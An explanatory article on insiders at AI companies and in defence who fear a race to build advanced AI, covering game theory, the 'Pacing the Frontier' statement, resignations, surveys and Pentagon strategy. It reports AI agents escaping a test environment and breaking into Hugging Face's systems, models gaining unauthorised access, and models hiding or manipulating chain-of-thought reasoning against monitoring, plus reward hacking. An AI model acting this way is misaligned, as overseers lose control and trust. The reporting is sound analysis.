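# Insider concern in AI companies and the defence sector about a race to build advanced AI

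## What is meant by an AI race

An AI race is a contest in which rivals hurry to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect whoever gets there first to gain the most. Politicians, military officers, company executives and researchers have used the phrase since the mid-2010s, mostly about the United States and China or about the companies that train the largest AI models. Many of these people are insiders, meaning current or former employees or leaders of an AI developer, a defence firm or a military body. A good number of these insiders fear the race they are part of.

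The word "race" has no settled meaning in discussions of AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses no single definition. Kahl and Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Three contests matter most for understanding what insiders worry about, and they have different competitors and prizes.

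### Companies, states and armed forces

Companies compete to build the most capable model. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. In late 2026, the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. These firms also compete for customers, investors and a small pool of researchers, and some of them offer researchers pay packages worth millions of dollars. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the only real race to the most advanced AI is this commercial one, mostly among American companies.

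States compete for the lead in AI as a whole, including chips, electricity, factories and technical standards as well as models. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, though Britain, India and many others have national AI strategies. It is unclear what would count as winning. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said the United States wins if 80 per cent of the world uses American technology. A country can also lead in one respect and trail in another. American companies have a narrow lead in models, according to Kahl and Mitre, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country.

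Armed forces compete to put AI into service for sifting intelligence, speeding up decisions or steering weapons. The American and Chinese militaries are the main rivals, but the most visible use is in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that both sides deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. A country with good AI models will not necessarily succeed in this contest. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy them slowly.

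The contests overlap, because armies buy from companies and governments treat companies as national assets. OpenAI, for example, dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. The overlap makes it easy to mistake evidence about one contest for evidence about another. If two laboratories in California rush out rival products in the same week, that is evidence about the laboratories but almost none about the Chinese government.

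### What the rivals expect to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and a few researchers say it already exists. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

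In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. This process might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence, but people disagree about how fast it would go and whether hardware or electricity would limit it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It is hard partly because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Much of the fear about racing comes from this problem, because alignment may take time to solve and a race pushes developers to move quickly.

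### Is there a finishing line?

In an arms race, two or more states build up military power in response to one another. Unlike a sporting race, it has no finishing line for one side to cross first. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other for well over a decade before the First World War, and no single ship could have ended the contest.

On present evidence, the commercial contest looks like a race with no finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes the possibility of a "perpetual R&D race", in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other without reaching an end point. Recent history fits that description. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four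 months later.

Recursive self-improvement is the possible exception, because a company whose AI improved itself fast enough might get so far ahead that the commercial contest would in effect be over. Insiders disagree about whether this will happen. Askell and colleagues called the case for such an endpoint speculative in 2019. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think the early stages of recursive self-improvement are arguably visible in the work that AI coding agents already do for AI developers. Arbel and Tokson remain doubtful because returns on research usually diminish, and a rival whose own systems began improving themselves soon afterwards would catch up.

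Many in Washington picture AI competition between states as a sporting race. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likened the contest with China to the space race. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes the underlying belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent strategic advantage. Arbel and Tokson object to the space race comparison because AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* contrasts the sprint to AGI with a marathon, in which the country that spreads AI most widely does best.

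Nuclear history can support either side, as Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes. In the Second World War it mattered a great deal who had the atomic bomb first. In the Cold War it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference. Which comparison fits depends on how powerful one expects AI to be and how close to open war one thinks the two countries are. (Whether they are in fact racing is a separate question, and a contested one.)

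The military contest is the one most often called an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) takes its test for an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined one in 1979 as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry, and the nations must be roughly comparable in strength. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

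American military spending on AI is too small to push the whole defence budget into Wallace's range, even if it has grown fast. Scharre cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on defence AI research and development in the fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent, but the two figures may not count the same things, so the difference may not reflect growth. He also spoke of an "adoption competition", which the military organisation best able to absorb the technology would win.

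The test suits ships and missiles, which an analyst can count, but it suits AI less well because AI is a general-purpose technology built into other things. Biologists use "arms race" more loosely, for predators and prey that evolve against each other, and Scharre accepts that this sense fits one part of the contest, where each military automates more to react as fast as the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that two armies may buy similar systems because each is modernising anyway, not in response to the other, and that this can look much like a race from outside.

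### Why rivals might hurry against their own wishes

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple account of why people would take part in a contest they fear. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between being careful and being fast. Being careful means more testing, more research into what could go wrong and sometimes a delayed release, all of which costs money and may mean losing the advantage of being first. The numbers below show how good each result is for each developer, though only their order matters.

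| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both are fast and each gets 2, although each would have had 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the choice is about safety, it leads to a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut safety because the others might, until all are less safe than they wish. A promise to be careful does not help much, since each developer still gains by breaking it. Avoiding this outcome requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a law or a fine.

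Whether developers in an AI race face a dilemma depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) explains that if both developers would rather both be fast than both be careful, the game is what theorists call Deadlock, and there is no dilemma between them. They hurry because they prefer the result, though outsiders who bear the risk may not. A developer is more likely to be in a true dilemma if it expects haste to end badly for itself as well.

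The game changes if a developer that is fast while the other is careful gets 2.5 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. The payoff might be lower perhaps because being first is worth less than the developer had thought, or because it too would suffer from an accident. Each developer now does best by being careful if the other is careful, and by being fast if the other is fast. This is called an assurance game. Both developers can end up careful or both fast, depending on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is better than two in three.

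In an assurance game, believable information about what the other developer is doing can be enough to slow both down, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is not. Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to take, and they listed five conditions that make mutual caution easier. Four of them change the payoffs: a larger shared gain when both developers are careful, a larger shared loss when both are fast, a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone, and a smaller gain for one that is fast alone. The remaining condition, trust, leaves the payoffs unchanged but makes each developer think the other is more likely to hold back.

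They also point out that coming first is not always an advantage. A company that enters a market late can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In such markets, companies are under less pressure to move fast, and the table above is too pessimistic.

States face a related problem called the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to defend itself, its rival cannot be sure that the steps are only defensive, so it responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the classic account in 1978, observed that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, so two rivals can both end up less safe than before, even if each only wanted to be left alone.

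Scharre thinks this describes military competition in AI much better than "arms race" does. It requires only that two militaries watch each other and assume the worst, even if there is no surge in spending and no finish line.

### Why a mistaken belief in a race still matters

In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The gap did not exist, but the belief helped drive spending on missiles. Belief in an AI race could have the same effect. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country sees the other's faster investment as aggressive intent and responds to it. The response is then taken as proof that the race was real all along. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, writes that even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared its rival was about to disarm it might attack first.

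The belief also shapes domestic policy before any rival has acted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the race with China as an argument against regulating AI companies. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Congress could drop a rule for this reason even if China were not racing.

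Some researchers treat talk of an AI race as a hazard in itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assess the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that some people seem to believe a race to AGI has already started, but do not believe this themselves.

The belief that there is a race, the race itself and the harm it would do each need separate evidence. When an executive or a general says that a race is under way, that is good evidence of what the speaker believes, or at least wants others to believe, but weaker evidence of what rivals are doing. Some of those who talk most about the race stand to gain investment or lighter regulation from such talk. Only people's conduct can show whether a race has made them less careful.

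## What people inside AI companies say about the race

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which is probably the best single piece of evidence about what people in these companies believe. The signatories write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that through recursive self-improvement AI might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need to buy time, but each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

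They therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

Several of the signatories, who write that they cannot slow down alone, help to set the pace of AI development themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The list also includes Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment work at Google.

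The signatories want the option of slowing AI later and do not call for anyone to stop now, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. CNN's headline for the report by Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated the request. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the statement, thinks so many people could sign because they did not have to agree that the time to slow down had come, or on how bad the dangers were (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). The Decoder also reported that the signatories disagree among themselves. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants the option of slowing down, but poor evidence that they think racing has already done harm.

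About 70 signatories added personal comments to the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and that no actor is willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, expects that new models every couple of weeks will raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. He worries that efforts to reduce the risks will fall behind, and that international competition will leave less and less room for error. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to "a mindless race" without assurances about safety or the public interest. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

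Schulman's point matters if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it expected the others to, because a public list of senior people at rival companies might change those expectations. In a prisoner's dilemma the list would change nothing, because each company would do better by racing whatever it expected the others to do.

### How many signed

The list had 1,134 signatures on the evening of 28 July, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day. By 9 September there were more than 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

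These are small shares of the workforce. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of employees LinkedIn listed for each company.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
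| All three | about 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles go out of date and some of the Google signatories may work outside DeepMind. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, and the Google signatories are about 0.1 per cent of that number. Trask also counted within a day of publication, when many employees may not have seen the statement. The later signatures would raise the total for the three companies to about 5 per cent at most.

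The other 95 per cent did not necessarily oppose the statement. Many of them work in sales, law or recruitment and may have no firm view. Others may have been nervous about signing. On launch day 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public list, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. But the statement was not a call for pacing from AI companies' staff in general. Senior people were much more likely to sign than others, and Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on them. He also noticed that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

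The companies' approval makes the number harder to interpret. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so an employee who signed was not defying an employer. In October 2025 a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, had published a much stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The institute's count of signatories, *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), lists only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, and none of their leaders, though the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai did sign. The later statement's weaker request and the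 employers' support must explain part of the difference, and events between the two statements may also have contributed.

### From private worry to public alarm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About a week after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, PBS reported. The incidents frightened many researchers at both companies. The incidents are evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their most capable systems, but they do not by themselves show that competition was to blame.

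On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts had more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) observed that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was the size of the audience.

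Coxon wrote that people at OpenAI carry on because they have not really taken in how much is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that no rival would be as responsible as they are. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build advanced AI.

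This trap differs slightly from the prisoner's dilemma. In Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff hurry because they believe the whole world will be safer if they win. But any company can reason this way, and its staff are badly placed to judge whether they really are the most responsible. If two companies each believe they are the most responsible, both will race and think they are right to do so.

Two of Coxon's colleagues backed parts of his account while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure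 and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees were more concerned.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, so no one can check it against a record of similar events. Many serious researchers would give a far lower number. He and Marks can speak with authority about the state of the work they lead, and both were blunt about it. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

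Coxon's evidence that racing has made Anthropic less safe is weaker than his post suggests. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His worry was about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had also been there for only four months. His testimony is still good evidence of the pressure to race and of how people justify giving in to it.

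### Why OpenAI's chief scientist keeps going

Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* how someone near the top of a frontier developer can fear the race and still stay in it. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he is concerned that no one is prepared for the consequences.

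Pachocki is concerned partly because monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, is becoming less reliable. This has been OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave in new situations. The company avoids rewarding or punishing the reasoning, so that models have no incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and can do more reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

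Pachocki writes that around 2017 OpenAI's researchers saw that larger computers reliably produced better AI. They sought far more computing power than they had planned to use because they believed it was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence AGI's effect on the world. He now gives the same reason for directing research towards recursive self-improvement, but says that greatly accelerating such research may not be the right choice for researchers as a whole.

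His second argument does not depend on beating anyone to AGI. He says society will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI in other hands, for instance by finding security holes before attackers do. He thinks this is the strongest case for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but he warns against using it to excuse recklessness and calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and he wants binding rules.

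Coxon and Pachocki both think that the danger is real, that competition makes it worse and that private companies cannot deal with it alone. They disagree about whether a worried person does more good by staying at the frontier. The case for staying is strongest if safety research depends on having the newest models. Pachocki thinks it largely does, and points out that advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor the chain of thought. If being at the frontier mostly means pushing it forward, there is more reason to leave. Nolan reports that on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki's post appeared, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. It is hard to tell from outside whether this was a careful company keeping its influence or a worried one failing to stop.

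### What staff say to each other

Private conversations are less open than public statements to the suspicion that people are saying what suits their employer or audience. After Coxon resigned, New York Times reporters spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google for an article that The Irish Times also carried. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public."

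Nine of the people interviewed said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met after the Hugging Face incident to discuss what to do. Many at these meetings agreed that companies were building AI too fast. After Coxon's posts, some workers urged top executives to pause development, according to six of the people interviewed. Former and current employees have also begun to organise. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

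A few current and former employees spoke under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, told Reuters that if companies kept up their pace, they would not be able to spot problems in time to fix them (report carried by the Cyprus Mail).

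The messages make it unlikely that the fear expressed in public is all performance, but they do not show how common that fear is. A dozen people, some of them probably chosen because they were worried, cannot represent tens of thousands, and group chats about AI safety attract people who already care about the subject.

Some of the most powerful people in the industry disagree. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in September that each company should set its own pace without coordinating with others, because heavy liability for harm caused by its models gives it a strong reason to prevent that harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, rejected calls for a pause and said that more powerful systems are essential to progress. Both men have obvious commercial reasons for their views, as do many of the people on the other side.

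### What surveys find

Surveys can avoid some of these problems because they can include people who never volunteered an opinion. The results of the largest survey of AI researchers differ greatly from the testimony. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a study from University College London, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 of them started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. After removing unusable responses, the team had 4,260 to analyse.

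A total of 3,718 people answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent).

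Hardly anyone mentioned a race. International competition and conflict accounted for 0.2 per cent, or fewer than ten people, the speed of development for 1.6 per cent and the pursuit of profit for 3.2 per cent. The team sorted the answers into categories by hand and had no category for competition between AI companies. Of the researchers, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

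A smaller study of people who specialise in AI risk found much more concern about racing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 members from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three online rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, including "competitive dynamics", defined as companies or states rushing AI into use for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems.

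The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual. This was level with the two other highest risks, dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 per cent). Their estimates were higher for dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0 per cent).

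The experts also thought that if companies and governments made pragmatic, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics would fall to 7 per cent, one of the largest falls for any risk in the study. This may mean that they regard racing as unusually fixable, but Saeri and colleagues caution that risks which start high have further to fall.

The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who specialise in a danger may be inclined to think it serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that such specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than good forecasters do. Their definition of catastrophe is also much broader than human extinction and could include a single very expensive cyberattack caused by a race, so the 16.6 per cent cannot be compared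 with Hubinger's 10 per cent.

### Why the surveys and the testimony differ

Much of the gap comes from what each group was asked. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for one main worry, and a race is more naturally seen as a cause of other worries. Someone who fears that criminals will use AI to write malware may also think that competition leads companies to release models too early, but the survey would count that person only under malicious use. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* only had to accept a sentence that already mentioned the race.

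The Delphi study shows a similar gap. Experts rated competitive dynamics level with the top risks on severity, but when every expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, it was not among the five chosen most often. Those were weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities. The two questions had slightly different respondents, since only those who claimed relevant expertise rated each risk's severity. Still, experts seem able to consider racing very dangerous without placing it among their top three concerns.

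A person's main worry also doesn't show how likely they think disaster is. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome from AI at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. A person could believe that and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to such surveys because the surveys treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. That is a reasonable objection to taking the 5 per cent literally, but the 3.4 per cent still doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is possible.

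The London survey closed in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1 and two years before the Hugging Face incident. Researchers might well answer the same question differently in late 2026.

The two kinds of evidence also come from different people. In the London survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The rest worked in government or in companies of all kinds, so only a small share of respondents can have worked at frontier developers. Perhaps people at those developers are more afraid because they see the newest systems first. Marks's remark about senior employees implies this, and the number of senior names on *Pacing the Frontier* is consistent with it, though that could also reflect an effort to recruit famous signatories. O'Donovan and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the sociology of science, that people closest to a technology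 tend to be the least certain about it.

The data do not settle this. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share of researchers naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities, which counts against the idea that commercial work in itself makes people more afraid. But an industry researcher who improves a retailer's recommendations has no better view of frontier AI development than a professor does. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and their main rivals would be far more informative than the letters or the existing surveys.

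### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think financial interest is a simpler explanation for the testimony. By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that their valuations could approach $2 trillion for Anthropic and exceed $1 trillion for OpenAI. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and many employees own shares and would gain if investors believed this.

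Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Donald Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China.

Coxon anticipated the charge, writing in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but an effective campaign to slow AI down would be more likely to lower their price than raise it. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence would also be an unlikely way to promote its shares.

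The objection is stronger against the companies than against their staff. Anthropic and OpenAI give up little by endorsing a request for tools that might one day slow every developer, and a slowdown that bound them all equally could benefit those already ahead. Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower development, is open to the same suspicion. The objection is much weaker against people who resign, give up money or complain in private to colleagues. It also does not easily explain why Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were writing about competition and safety at OpenAI in 2019, when neither of these share sales was in prospect.

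Most of the insiders are probably sincere, but they could still be wrong about their rivals. Coxon himself told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" behind the case for pushing ahead. An Anthropic researcher knows a lot about the pressure inside Anthropic, less about what OpenAI would do if Anthropic slowed down, and very little about what the Chinese government would do.

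## What military officials and defence firms say about the race

Most military officials and defence contractors who talk about an AI race want to win it. Unlike the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, they rarely ask for a way to slow down, and their usual complaint is that their own side is too slow. A minority fear the race. Most of them have left government, and some want the armed forces to move faster anyway.

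### How the Pentagon came to see a race

By the mid-2010s American defence officials worried that China and Russia were catching up in military technology. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, looked to AI and autonomous machines for an advantage those countries could not easily copy. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) reports that at the end of 2015 the Pentagon requested between $12 billion and $15 billion for AI and autonomous weapons in its 2017 budget. That sum probably covered many other things too, since Scharre cites an estimate of only $5 billion for defence AI research in 2020.

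Rodriguez also quotes Work asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Such competition might make military leaders feel they have to buy machines they distrust.

In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, led by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, to bring commercial AI into the armed forces. Work had China and Russia in mind, but the immediate reason was that the military was collecting more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of. Its own laboratories could offer nothing useful for at least two years. "We had a problem we could not solve without A.I.," Shanahan recalls in The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published in April 2026.

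The Pentagon hired Google to help write software to sift the drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested that their company should not help pick targets for drone strikes. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, took over Maven in 2019. By then Shanahan was running the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

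Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work was his deputy. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Several commissioners held senior posts at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sell computing services to the government.

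### The strategy of January 2026

The most important official statement about a military AI race is a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, signed it on 9 January. The race he describes has no set end, much like the commercial one. He writes that the transformation of warfare by AI "is a race", that it will stay one "for the foreseeable future", and that "therefore speed wins".

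Hegseth writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." He does not define "alignment." AI researchers would take it to mean making AI systems behave as intended, but in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times it might also mean agreement on a plan among the department's offices.

He therefore wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and orders that this be a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" is to meet every month and may waive any requirement not set by statute. He lists data sharing, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation among the possible "blockers". He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a phrase at the centre of the Pentagon's later dispute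 with Anthropic.

In the unclassified text, Hegseth refers to rivals only as "adversaries" and "the enemy", and he says American companies are speeding up the race. The text contains no evidence about what China or Russia is doing, though the classified annexes may.

Other officials use the same language. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", ExecutiveGov reported. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower development, Politico quoted the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, as saying that staying ahead in AI was probably among the country's most important tasks and that the United States could not lose this race, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. In his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial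 Intelligence Strategy*, Meink had already told his commanders to "dismantle barriers".

### What officials mean by advanced AI

Hegseth's memorandum launched seven projects, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. The projects show roughly what the Pentagon hopes to get from AI.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
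| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
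| Enterprise Agents | Use AI agents for office work |

None of these projects aims to build AGI, and Hegseth does not mention AGI or superintelligence in the unclassified text. He uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, to explain why the department should be able to replace software components quickly.

In March 2026, a week after American and Israeli forces struck Iran, a Pentagon official demonstrated Maven at a conference that Palantir streamed online. An officer clicked on a row of white trucks in a satellite feed. Within seconds the software suggested a weapon, worked out the fuel and ammunition needed, weighed the cost and produced a plan for a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the human part amounted to "left click, right click, left click".

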